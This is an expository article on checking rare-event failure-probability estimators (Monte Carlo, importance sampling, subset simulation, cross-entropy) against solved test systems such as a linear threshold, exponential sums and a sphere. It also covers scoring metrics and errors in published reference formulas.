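# Test systems with known failure probabilities for checking rare-event estimators

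## How rare failure probabilities are estimated, and why the estimators need a known answer

A test system with a known failure probability is a simple mathematical model whose chance of failure can be calculated exactly, or very nearly. Researchers use such models to check rare-event estimators, which are computer methods that estimate how often a bridge, a power plant or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software fails when failures are very uncommon. A real system makes a poor check because nobody knows its true failure rate. Structural engineers developed many of the methods, and Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, puts the probabilities in their literature between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-9}$.

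### The failure probability

A system has uncertain inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as loads, material strengths or sensor errors, and a probability density $f(x)$ describes how likely each combination is. A performance function $g(x)$ turns the inputs into one number, the distance from failure. The system fails when $g(x) \le 0$. (Zuev has failure above a threshold; changing the sign of $g$ converts one convention into the other.) The failure region $F$ is the set of all inputs with $g(x) \le 0$, and the failure probability is the integral of the density over it:

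$$p = P(g(X) \le 0) = \int_F f(x)\,dx$$

An imaginary footbridge has two inputs, $x_1$ for wind and $x_2$ for the weight of the crowd, each rescaled to a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Wind tears the deck once $x_1$ reaches 4, and the crowd buckles it once $x_2$ reaches 4.5. A suitable performance function is $g = \min(4 - x_1,\ 4.5 - x_2)$. When the two inputs are plotted against each other, the likely values form a round cloud at the origin that thins out quickly. The failure region is everything to the right of a vertical line at 4 or above a horizontal line at 4.5. These two ways of failing are called failure modes, and they overlap only in a far corner that the inputs almost never reach. The design point is the most probable failing input. The density of standard Gaussian inputs depends only on the distance from the origin, so the design point is the nearest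 failing point, here $(4, 0)$. Wind contributes $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ and the crowd $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, for a failure probability of $3.51 \times 10^{-5}$.

The footbridge is easy because both boundaries are straight lines and $g$ is a formula. In practice $g$ is usually a long computer simulation, and the failure region isn't known in advance. Laying a grid over the $d$ inputs and adding up the density at the failing points takes $n^d$ simulations, where $n$ is the number of points along each axis. With ten points per axis, that is 100 simulations for two inputs and a million for six. Zuev remarks that problems with about a thousand inputs are not unusual, for example when a load varies over time and each moment adds an input. Grids are infeasible for problems that large, so random sampling is used instead.

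### What crude Monte Carlo costs

Crude Monte Carlo draws $N$ inputs from their own distribution, runs the system on each and reports the fraction that fail. Let $I_i$ be 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Each $I_i$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $N$ independent runs has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/N$. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an estimate divided by its mean, follows at once:

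$$\delta = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

The error does not depend on the number of inputs $d$, which is the great advantage over a grid, but it grows as $p$ shrinks. Since $Np$ is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures one has seen, and a 10% error takes about a hundred of them. This requires $N \approx 100/p$ runs, a rule that also appears in *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial from Sandia National Laboratories' PyApprox software library. For $p = 10^{-6}$, that is $10^8$ runs, or a little over three years of computing at one second per run.

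With a smaller budget, the estimate is often zero rather than just imprecise. Ten thousand runs of the footbridge produce 0.35 failures on average, so about 70% of such experiments contain no failures and give an estimated probability of zero. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes the same difficulty for autonomous aircraft systems, where failures are rare and simulations take a lot of computation.

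### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one under which the system fails often, and then corrects for the switch. The substitute is the proposal distribution, with density $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral changes nothing:

$$p = \int_F \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$. One therefore draws $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from $q$, runs the system on each, gives every failing draw the importance weight $w_i = f(x_i)/q(x_i)$ and every safe draw zero, and takes the mean:

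$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The estimator is unbiased (its average over endless repetitions equals $p$) for any $q$ that is positive wherever a failing input has positive density. The choice of such a $q$ affects only the variance. For the footbridge, one might move the centre of the Gaussian cloud to $(4, 0)$. About half the draws then fail, and a draw at the design point has a weight of $e^{-8}$, or roughly 0.0003.

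There is a perfect proposal, $q^*(x) = \mathbf{1}_F(x) f(x)/p$, which is the true distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from it fails and every weight equals exactly $p$, so a single run would give the answer with zero variance. As Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, point out, this is no use as it stands, since $p$ appears in the definition. It does serve as a target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of draws one needs is about $\exp(D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q^*$ and $q$:

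$$D(q^*\,\|\,q) = \int q^*(x)\,\ln\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as $q$ puts too little probability in places where $q^*$ has some. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence, so a moderately bad proposal can require very many samples. Computing $D$ requires knowing the failure region, and Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their formula is therefore of little direct help to someone who is sampling because they don't know that region.

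### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck devised subset simulation for tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. It reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. Zuev's illustration is a run of $m$ heads from a fair coin. The whole run has probability $1/2^m$, but one can get there by asking only for a head on the first toss, then for a head on the second given the first, and so on, and each of those questions has the easy answer 1/2. For a system with a performance function, the easier events are milder versions of failure, $F_t = \{g(x) \le \gamma_t\}$, with thresholds $\gamma_1 > \gamma_2 > \dots > \gamma_T = 0$. Each contains the next, so the probabilities multiply:

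$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_T \mid F_{T-1})$$

The algorithm finds the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from $f$, run the system on each and sort the results by $g$. Very likely none has failed.
2. Set $\gamma_1$ so that a fixed share $\rho$ of the draws, often 10%, lies at or below it. The estimate of $P(F_1)$ is then $\rho$ by construction.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of those draws. This is a random walk in which each position depends only on the one before. The chain proposes a small step, accepts or refuses it in such a way that its positions follow $f$ in the long run, and refuses any step that leaves $F_1$. Continue until there are $N$ points inside $F_1$.
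4. Sort again, lower the threshold again, and repeat until it reaches zero. The last factor, $\hat p_T$, is the share of the final population that has really failed.

The estimate is $\hat p = \rho^{T-1}\hat p_T$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a thousand points per level, estimating a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ takes about six levels and fewer than 6,000 runs. Crude Monte Carlo with 6,000 runs would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero, though the multilevel estimate is less precise than one from $10^8$ crude runs.

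Successive positions of a chain resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) lists this dependence as the method's drawback. The more serious problem is that all later populations descend from the samples that survive the first few levels. If no samples leading to a particular failure mode survive those levels, the method is unlikely to find that mode later. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe how the chains can become stuck in one part of the input space, so that the calculation misses whole failure modes.

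### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method automates the choice of $q$ in importance sampling. The user picks a family of distributions $q(x; v)$ with adjustable parameters $v$, such as Gaussians with any mean and spread, and the method looks for the member closest to the perfect proposal $q^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It minimises this divergence instead of the variance of the estimate because, according to *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample* (2022), the variance problem is not convex and has no closed-form solution even for Gaussians, so solving it numerically can take an extremely large amount of computation.

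Since early draws contain no failures to learn from, the method borrows the trick of a moving threshold. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) sets out the usual multi-level version. At step $t$ one draws from the current proposal $q(x; v_t)$, runs the system, sorts the draws by performance and sets a temporary threshold $\gamma_t$ that only the best-placed fraction $\rho$ passes. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give 1% to 20% as the common range for that fraction. The draws that pass determine the next proposal:

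$$v_{t+1} = \arg\max_{v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \le \gamma_t\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i; v_t)}\,\ln q(x_i; v)$$

This is maximum likelihood with importance weights. For a Gaussian family, the new mean is the weighted average of the retained draws, and the new covariance is their weighted covariance. Once the threshold reaches zero, a final round of importance sampling with the fitted proposal produces the estimate. This round usually doesn't use the earlier draws. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) describes this as a waste of computationally demanding simulations.

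The choice of distribution family limits how good the fit can be. One narrow Gaussian cannot cover the modes at both $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4.5)$, and if the retained draws gather near one of them, the next proposal will produce still more draws there. A mixture of several Gaussians could cover both modes, but only if the user chooses a mixture and the fitting finds both modes.

### Why an estimator cannot check itself

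Suppose one of these methods returns $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for a real bridge. There is nothing to hold the figure against, because anyone who knew the true rate would not have run the method. What the user has instead is an error bar. In importance sampling the usual one is the estimated coefficient of variation,

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{\hat p}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(W_i - \hat p\right)^2}$$

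where $W_i$ is the weight of draw $i$ if it failed and zero if it did not. Every quantity in the formula comes from the draws that the method happened to make. The algorithm of Kinnear and DiazDelaO even uses it as a stopping rule and ends once $\hat\delta$ falls to 0.1.

The footbridge example shows what this leaves out. With the proposal at $(4, 0)$, 100,000 draws give an estimate near $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ with an error bar of about 0.7%. The true value is $3.51 \times 10^{-5}$, about sixteen error bars away, because the draws never reach the part of the crowd mode where calm wind makes failure most likely. Here the estimate misses only a tenth of the total. If the search had found the crowd mode first and put the proposal at $(0, 4.5)$, the estimate would have been $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, about a tenth of the true value, with an error bar just as narrow.

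Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe the general pattern. A badly chosen proposal may yield many failures with moderate weights, so the sample variance looks acceptable even though the likeliest failures, whose weights would be enormous, have not yet been drawn. With too few draws, the estimator either finds no failures or settles on the probability of only part of the failure region, and which part depends on the proposal. Repeating the run will therefore tend to give the same low estimate. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, extend the warning to subset simulation and the cross-entropy method when engineers apply them to safety-critical systems whose inner workings they cannot analyse. They argue that, without a proof that the method has accounted for every important region,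 it may underestimate the risk with no sign that it has done so.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that small error bars can be misleading. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will with high probability have fallen below that tolerance. Some problems need arbitrarily more draws than that, so a test that stops once the variance is below the tolerance must sometimes stop too early. The theorem establishes this only in principle, because its bound is far too large to use in practice (about $2 \times 10^{303}$ draws for a tolerance of 0.1). In a more realistic example, they drew the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and weighted the draws to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They then estimated the total probability of all outcomes, which has to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small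 as the sample grew to a million, and they could show that this was falsely reassuring only because they knew the correct answer.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose another diagnostic, the average share of the total weight held by the largest single weight. A small share suggests that no single draw dominates, and in the coin example this diagnostic detected the problem that the standard deviation missed. But they also give an example where it fails. Whole numbers are drawn uniformly from one to a million, while the true distribution places just over half its probability on one million and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss one million. Every weight is then exactly 1/2, so the largest is a thousandth of the total and the estimated variance is zero, but the estimate of a quantity that must equal 1 is 0.5.

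Markov chains have their own diagnostic, $\hat R$, which compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that diagnostics computed from a simulation's output have a real chance of passing an inaccurate run as well as an accurate one. The proof covers chains that propose each new position independently of the current one, so it does not directly apply to subset simulation, which takes small steps. Subset simulation still has the same underlying difficulty, because chains that are all in the same failure mode will agree with each other even if they have missed others.

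Running a second method on the same real system is a better check, and disagreement is valuable evidence that something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both methods can fail for the same reason. Subset simulation and the cross-entropy method, for example, both use the draws with the lowest $g$ to decide where to sample next, so a performance function that causes one to give a wrong estimate is likely to do the same to the other.

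A system with a known failure probability provides a reference value that doesn't depend on the estimator's own samples. The person who builds the test knows how many failure modes there are, where they lie and how much each contributes, so they can trace an underestimate to the mode the estimator missed. They can also make failure a thousand times rarer by moving a threshold.

### Where the known answer comes from

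An estimate can be checked only as precisely as the reference value is known. The best reference values come from closed formulas. For the footbridge, the formula is $1 - \Phi(4)\,\Phi(4.5)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below $t$. A linear threshold in any number of dimensions has an equally short formula. These formulas can be evaluated to as many digits as needed, but in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $1 - \Phi(8)$ comes out about 7% too high and $1 - \Phi(9)$ comes out as zero, because the computer cannot accurately store numbers that close to 1. Statistical libraries offer a separate function for the upper tail that avoids the subtraction.

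When no formula exists but there are few inputs, the failure probability can be computed by numerical integration. The PyApprox tutorial does this for a beam with two uncertain stiffnesses. It evaluates the beam at 40 points along each axis, 1,600 in all, and adds up the weights of the points where the deflection exceeds a threshold, which gives a failure probability of about 0.005. The tutorial calls this the true probability, though it is an approximation. Such grids are very accurate for smooth functions, but a failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so the sum changes in steps as the boundary passes from one grid point to the next. Two sensible precautions are refining the grid until the result stops changing and, when the boundary's position is known, integrating separately on each side of it.

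The last resort is a crude Monte Carlo run so large that its error hardly matters. Zuev notes that crude Monte Carlo takes too much computation for routine work but is robust enough that people often use it to check other methods. If the test function is quick to evaluate, $10^8$ runs are practical. The precision depends on the number of failures observed. Kanjilal and Bect obtained a reference value of $3.19 \times 10^{-5}$ for one of their test functions from $10^8$ draws, which means about 3,190 failures and an error of 1.8%. Kinnear and DiazDelaO obtained $3.18 \times 10^{-5}$ for the same function with a run of the same size, well within that error. For a second function, Kanjilal and Bect report $1.33 \times 10^{-6}$, which is based on only about 133 failures and has an error of almost 9%. That is precise enough to detect an estimator that is wrong by a factor of two, but not a bias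 of 5%.

### Scoring an estimator

A single run compared with a reference value proves little, because the estimate may be close or far off by chance. Evaluators usually run the estimator many times with new random numbers and score all the estimates together. No single score is enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true probability is $10^{-5}$ and there are two failure modes, one of which accounts for 99% of it. In nine runs out of ten, the estimator finds only the smaller mode and returns $10^{-7}$. In the tenth, it finds both and returns $9.91 \times 10^{-5}$, which is too high. Every run gives an interval of plus or minus 20%.

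| Measure | Definition | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Mean of the estimates minus the true value | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of the estimates across runs, divided by their mean | 3.0 |
| Log error | Root-mean-square difference between the base-10 logarithms of estimate and true value | 1.9 |
| Interval coverage | Share of runs whose confidence interval contains the true value | 0% |
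| Mode coverage | Share of the failure modes that a run has sampled, averaged over runs | 55% |

This estimator is unbiased, but every run gives a poor estimate. The mean is correct because a rare large overestimate offsets nine underestimates, so a single run will most likely underestimate the failure probability by a factor of a hundred. The high coefficient of variation across runs shows that the runs disagree. It differs from the $\hat\delta$ computed within a single run, and comparing the two is one of the most useful checks a solved system allows. However, a low coefficient of variation across runs does not guarantee accuracy, because an estimator that missed the large mode every time would have a value near zero.

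The log error catches both kinds of fault. Kanjilal and Bect compute it over $m$ runs as

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\log_{10}\frac{\hat p_i}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference value. A log error of 1 means typically wrong by a factor of ten, in either direction. This suits rare events, where the order of magnitude is often what people need, and it stops a few large overestimates from cancelling many small ones. It breaks down when a run returns zero, which has no logarithm. For crude Monte Carlo on a small budget that is the normal outcome, so a study that reports log errors should also report how many runs found nothing.

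The number of repetitions also matters, because the mean of $m$ runs has a relative error equal to the coefficient of variation divided by $\sqrt{m}$. For an estimator with a coefficient of variation of 3, the relative error is 3% with the 10,000 repetitions that Kanjilal and Bect used, and 30% with the 100 that Kinnear and DiazDelaO used. With 100 repetitions, an apparent bias of 25% may therefore be just noise.

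Confidence intervals that claim 95% coverage should contain the true value in about 95% of runs, and a system with a known failure probability is a good place to check this. Measuring mode coverage, the share of failure modes a run has found, also requires knowing which modes exist. It is worth recording even when the estimated total looks right. Kanjilal and Bect stress that engineers want the contribution of each mode as well as the overall probability, because different modes need different repairs. On the footbridge, one calls for a windbreak and another for a limit on visitors.

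## One failure region: a linear threshold in any number of dimensions

If wind were the only thing that could bring down the footbridge, its failure region would have one straight edge. The simplest solved system extends that case to $d$ inputs, all independent standard Gaussians, with the performance function

$$g(u) = \beta - \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i$$

The system is like a beam that carries $d$ small loads and breaks when their scaled sum reaches $\beta$. The tester sets how rare failure is with $\beta$, and can change the number of inputs $d$ without affecting that rarity.

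This problem is the first in *Reliability analysis examples* (2018), a five-page sheet from the Engineering Risk Analysis Group at the Technical University of Munich. The sheet credits it to *A benchmark study on importance sampling techniques in structural reliability* (Engelund and Rackwitz, 1993). In *A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation*, dos Santos and Beck (2014) cite only three studies that compare several sampling techniques over a larger number of problems, including Engelund and Rackwitz's. They complain that people who introduce a new technique usually test it on two or three problems and compare it with one or two other techniques.

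The Munich group solves the six problems on its sheet in MATLAB and Python, using subset simulation, the cross-entropy method and other methods. The code was still in use in 2026, when Kinnear and DiazDelaO took their comparison estimators from it. Three of the six problems have a single failure region and an exact formula for the failure probability with any number of inputs. The other three are two-dimensional, with several boundaries or design points and failure probabilities of a few in a thousand. For one of them, a system with four branches, the reference value comes from a million crude Monte Carlo draws and so has an error of about 2%.

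### Why the dimension drops out

The sum of $d$ independent standard Gaussians is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $d$. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ brings the variance back to 1, so the scaled sum $Z$ is a standard Gaussian whatever $d$ is, and

$$p = P(Z \ge \beta) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

The geometry gives the same answer. The boundary is a flat surface at distance $\beta$ from the origin, and the Gaussian distribution is rotationally symmetric. We can therefore rotate the axes so that the first is perpendicular to the boundary, and failure then depends only on the first of the $d$ coordinates.

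The Munich group uses $\beta = 3.0902$, for which $p = 10^{-3}$. Every coordinate of the design point equals $\beta/\sqrt d$, which is 2.19 with two inputs and 0.098 with a thousand. With a thousand inputs, no single input is unusual at the design point, and failure comes from a slight shift shared by all of them.

In high dimensions, failing draws lie far from the design point, which is the failing input with the highest probability density. A draw of 1,000 standard Gaussians typically lies about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the origin, because there is so much more volume further out. Failing draws lie at about 31.8, while the design point is at 3.09. The design point is useful only because it gives the direction in which to look for failures.

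### Moving the proposal to the design point

Let $a$ be the unit vector pointing at the boundary, so that $z = a\cdot u$ is the scaled sum and the design point is $\beta a$. Take as the proposal a Gaussian with the original spread, centred on the design point. The importance weight of a draw is then

$$w(u) = \frac{e^{-\|u\|^2/2}}{e^{-\|u-\beta a\|^2/2}} = e^{-\beta z + \beta^2/2}$$

It depends on $u$ only through $z$. The variance of one draw's contribution is its second moment minus $p^2$. Squaring the weight and averaging over the proposal $q$ is the same as averaging the unsquared weight over the true distribution $f$, because one factor $f/q$ turns the one average into the other:

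$$E_q\!\left[\mathbf 1_F\, w^2\right] = E_f\!\left[\mathbf 1_F\, w\right] = \int_\beta^\infty \varphi(z)\,e^{-\beta z+\beta^2/2}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Completing the square gives $\varphi(z)e^{-\beta z} = e^{\beta^2/2}\varphi(z+\beta)$. The remaining integral is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $2\beta$, so

$$E_q\!\left[\mathbf 1_F\, w^2\right] = e^{\beta^2}\,\Phi(-2\beta)$$

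For $\beta = 3.0902$, the second moment is $4.49 \times 10^{-6}$. Dividing by $p^2 = 10^{-6}$ and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 3.5 per draw, compared with $(1-p)/p = 999$ for crude Monte Carlo. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 350 draws with the shifted proposal and 99,900 with crude Monte Carlo.

The advantage widens as failure becomes rarer. For large $\beta$, the second moment divided by $p^2$ grows only as roughly $1.25\beta$. At $p = 10^{-9}$, where $\beta$ is about 6, the relative variance is 6.9, and a 10% error takes about 690 draws, compared with $10^{11}$ for crude Monte Carlo. Dos Santos and Beck likewise found importance sampling around design points extremely efficient for small probabilities, but warned that finding the design point can be difficult. It is trivial for a linear threshold, because the gradient of $g$ at any point gives the direction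 from the origin to the design point.

### What happens as inputs are added

The number of inputs appears nowhere in that derivation, so a perfectly placed proposal works as well with a thousand inputs as with two. Small imperfections are another matter. Suppose the proposal has the right centre, but a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 in the $d-1$ directions that run parallel to the boundary. Each of those directions multiplies the second moment by

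$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2-1}} \approx 1.015$$

With two inputs, the increase in the second moment would be too small to notice. With a hundred inputs the second moment is 4.5 times as large, and with a thousand it is about four million times as large.

Misplacing the centre has a similar effect. An error of length $\delta$ parallel to the boundary multiplies the second moment by $e^{\delta^2}$. Estimating the centre by averaging 100 independent failing draws leaves an error of about 0.1 in each coordinate. In a thousand dimensions the squared errors add up to $\delta^2 \approx 10$, which multiplies the second moment by about 22,000.

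In *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, Au and Beck drew attention to this problem for structures with many uncertain parameters. They found that, for standard Gaussian inputs, proposals built on design points remain usable if their covariance stays close to the identity matrix, so that the spread in every direction is close to the original. Proposals built from random preliminary samples generally become unusable.

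The cross-entropy method learns its proposal from random samples. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, tested it on the linear threshold with $\beta = 3.5$, fitting single Gaussians from 250 to 2,500 draws per level, and found that the estimates got worse as the dimension $d$ increased. They estimated that the fit needs roughly $d^2$ draws, as one would expect from the number of parameters, since the covariance matrix of a thousand inputs has about half a million separate entries.

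Their remedy uses the gradient of $g$ to find the few directions that matter and fits the Gaussian only along those. The linear threshold has one such direction. The coefficient of variation then stayed the same for 2, 358 and 1,000 inputs and for failure probabilities from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-10}$.

This is a real success, but the linear threshold could hardly suit such a method better, being a one-dimensional problem in disguise. Uribe and colleagues also bent the boundary by adding $\frac{\kappa}{4}(u_1-u_2)^2$ to $g$, which makes two directions matter. The difference $v = (u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ is a standard Gaussian independent of the sum, so the answer is still a simple integral:

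$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi\!\left(-\beta-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}v^2\right)\varphi(v)\,dv$$

For $\beta = 4$, the reference values are $6.62\times10^{-6}$ at $\kappa = 5$ and $4.73\times10^{-6}$ at $\kappa = 10$. With 1,000 draws per level, their method returned $6.61\times10^{-6}$ and $4.74\times10^{-6}$.

The linear case remains a standard first test. Tyagi and Fuhg (2025) used it in *Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis* to test DIRT, a method that builds a chain of transformations to turn ordinary random numbers into draws concentrated on the failure region. At $\beta = 3.5$ the exact failure probability is $2.33\times10^{-4}$. The table gives the mean estimates in units of $10^{-4}$, with coefficients of variation in brackets.

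| Inputs | Subset simulation | Cross-entropy | DIRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 (14%) | 2.87 (36%) | 2.30 (2.3%) |
| 25 | 2.45 (16%) | 2.19 (9%) | 2.30 (4.1%) |
| 50 | 2.32 (13%) | 1.76 (56%) | 2.36 (2.6%) |
| 75 | 2.29 (15%) | 2.27 (12%) | 2.32 (0.9%) |
| 100 | 2.28 (21%) | 1.22 (110%) | 2.33 (2.4%) |

Subset simulation used 15,000 evaluations of $g$ in every row, and its results barely changed with the number of inputs. With a hundred inputs, the cross-entropy method used 1.2 million evaluations, yet its estimates averaged about half the exact probability. Crude Monte Carlo with the same number of draws would have had an error of only 6%. At thresholds of 4.5 and above, with a hundred inputs, Tyagi and Fuhg could not get a correct cross-entropy estimate even with 500,000 draws per level. DIRT's estimates stayed within 3% of the exact value for probabilities down to $3\times10^{-14}$.

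Solving a system exactly also lets us calculate how much a method could improve. With a hundred inputs, DIRT needed about 82,000 evaluations to reach a 2.4% error. By the second-moment formula, the same number of draws from a Gaussian centred on the design point would have an error of 0.7%. The comparison is a little unfair because DIRT has to find the failure region. Still, it suggests that a good result on the linear threshold is weak evidence for a new method unless the method is also compared with the shifted Gaussian.

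### Sums of exponential inputs

The second solved system in the Munich sheet replaces the Gaussians with $d$ independent exponential inputs of mean 1, such as waiting times between breakdowns. Failure occurs when their sum reaches a threshold $c$, so $g(x) = c - \sum x_i$. The sum has a gamma distribution, and its upper tail is a short series:

$$p = P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d x_i \ge c\Big) = e^{-c}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{c^k}{k!}$$

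The series is the probability that fewer than $d$ breakdowns happen before time $c$, which is the same event as failure. With two inputs and $c = 9.233$, the failure probability is $10^{-3}$. Unlike the linear threshold, this system needs a new $c$ for each $d$ to keep $p$ fixed.

Exponential inputs add curvature to the test. Most of these estimators work on standard Gaussian inputs, so the user first converts each input by $x_i = -\ln\Phi(-u_i)$, which bends the straight boundary. This affects the first-order reliability method, an old technique that needs little computation. It finds the design point and replaces the true boundary with a flat one touching it there. The method is exact on the linear threshold, so that test cannot reveal its reliance on a flat boundary. For the two exponentials, the design point is at distance 3.296 from the origin, and the flat boundary gives $\Phi(-3.296)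 = 4.9\times10^{-4}$, half the true value.

One can also define failure as a sum that is too small, with $g(x) = \sum x_i - c$, which makes the boundary curve the other way. With two inputs and $c = 0.0454$, the true probability is again $10^{-3}$, and the first-order method returns $2.3\times10^{-3}$. It is worth running both versions because a tool that assumes a flat boundary will be too low on one and too high on the other.

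### The outside of a sphere

In the third system, failure means that the inputs lie at a distance of $r$ or more from the origin. The squared distance $\|u\|^2$ of $d$ standard Gaussians has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, so

$$p = P(\|u\|^2 \ge r^2) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2,\ r^2/2)}{\Gamma(d/2)}$$

where the numerator is the upper incomplete gamma function, $\Gamma(s,x) = \int_x^\infty t^{s-1}e^{-t}\,dt$. With two inputs this reduces to $e^{-r^2/2}$, and $r = 5.26$ gives just under $10^{-6}$. Every point on the boundary is equally near the origin, so there is no unique design point and no small set of directions that matters. For a method like that of Uribe and colleagues this is the hard case, just as the linear threshold was the easy one.

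The problem comes from Betz (2017), in *Bayesian inference of engineering models*, a Munich thesis that uses it, along with the linear and exponential cases, to compare Markov chain samplers. Its performance function has an unusual extra term:

$$g(u) = 1 - \frac{\|u\|^2}{r^2} - \frac{u_1}{r}\cdot\frac{1-(\|u\|/r)^m}{1+(\|u\|/r)^m}$$

The parameter $m$ can take any value from 0 to 4. Both parts of $g$ vanish on the sphere, and elsewhere the extra term is never large enough to change the sign of $g$. The failure region and its probability are therefore the same for every $m$, but the slope of $g$ changes. At $m = 0$ the function falls equally in all directions. At $m = 2$ it is three times as steep at the boundary point where $u_1 = -r$ as at the one where $u_1 = r$. At $m = 4$ its slope is zero at the point where $u_1 = r$.

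Crude Monte Carlo uses only the sign of $g$, so with the same random draws it returns the same estimate for every $m$. Subset simulation and the cross-entropy method rank their draws by $g$, which can misdirect their sampling. At $m = 4$, a draw halfway to the boundary along the positive $u_1$ axis has the same value of $g$ as one 92% of the way there along the negative axis. The early populations will concentrate on the positive side, although failures are equally likely on both sides. If the estimates drift as $m$ goes from 0 to 4, the tool is responding to the shape of $g$ as well as to the failure region.

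The same test is useful for methods that replace a computationally demanding $g$ with a faster approximation. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020), which fits local statistical models of $g$ inside subset simulation, includes the sphere with $r = 5.26$ among its examples.

### Checking the answer key

The sphere formula in the Engineering Risk Analysis Group's Munich sheet is wrong except when $d = 2$. It gives the second argument of the incomplete gamma function as $r^2/d$, where it should be $r^2/2$. The sheet's example uses $d = 2$, so its printed value of $10^{-6}$ is correct and doesn't reveal the mistake. With ten inputs and $r = 6.845$, the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$ but the printed formula gives 0.50, so a correct estimate would appear too low by a factor of half a million.

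Two easy checks catch this error. The first is to derive the answer another way. The squares of two standard Gaussians add up to twice an exponential input, so for even $d$ the sphere is the exponential-sum problem with $d/2$ inputs and $c = r^2/2$, and the short series must give the same probability. The second is to move the threshold until failure is common and count failures in a crude Monte Carlo sample. With ten inputs and $r = 4$, the correct formula gives 0.0996 and the printed one 0.976, so a hundred draws are enough to show which is right.

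The exponential problem in the sheet has a smaller flaw. The group mentions failure in both tails but gives the formula $1 - F(c)$, where $F$ is the gamma distribution function. This formula holds only when failure means a large sum. When failure means a small sum, the probability is $F(c)$. Confusing the two would turn 0.001 into 0.999, an error most people would notice.

Even a value as simple as $\Phi(-\beta)$ can be misprinted. Tyagi and Fuhg list the exact probability at a threshold of 5.5 as $1.9\times10^{-9}$, but it is $1.9\times10^{-8}$. Their own estimates, $1.88\times10^{-8}$ from DIRT and $2.10\times10^{-8}$ from subset simulation, are close to the correct value, but both would have a log error of about 1 if scored against the printed one. When two quite different methods agree with each other but not with the reference value, the reference value is worth rechecking.

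### What one region can and cannot test

When the known failure probability is correct, these systems are very good at exposing errors in code. Suppose a programmer omits the constant $e^{\beta^2/2}$ from the importance weight. At $\beta = 3.0902$, every estimate is then 118 times too low. The estimated coefficient of variation does not change, because all the weights shrink by the same factor, so only a comparison with the known probability reveals the error.

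Some mistakes are hard to notice when there are few inputs. If the proposal has a standard deviation of 1.1 in every direction and the code omits the factor $1.1^d$ from its density, the estimate is 17% too low with two inputs, which could be mistaken for noise in a short run. With a hundred inputs, it is too low by a factor of nearly 14,000. A plot of the logarithm of the estimate against $d$ is a falling straight line whose slope gives the missing factor.

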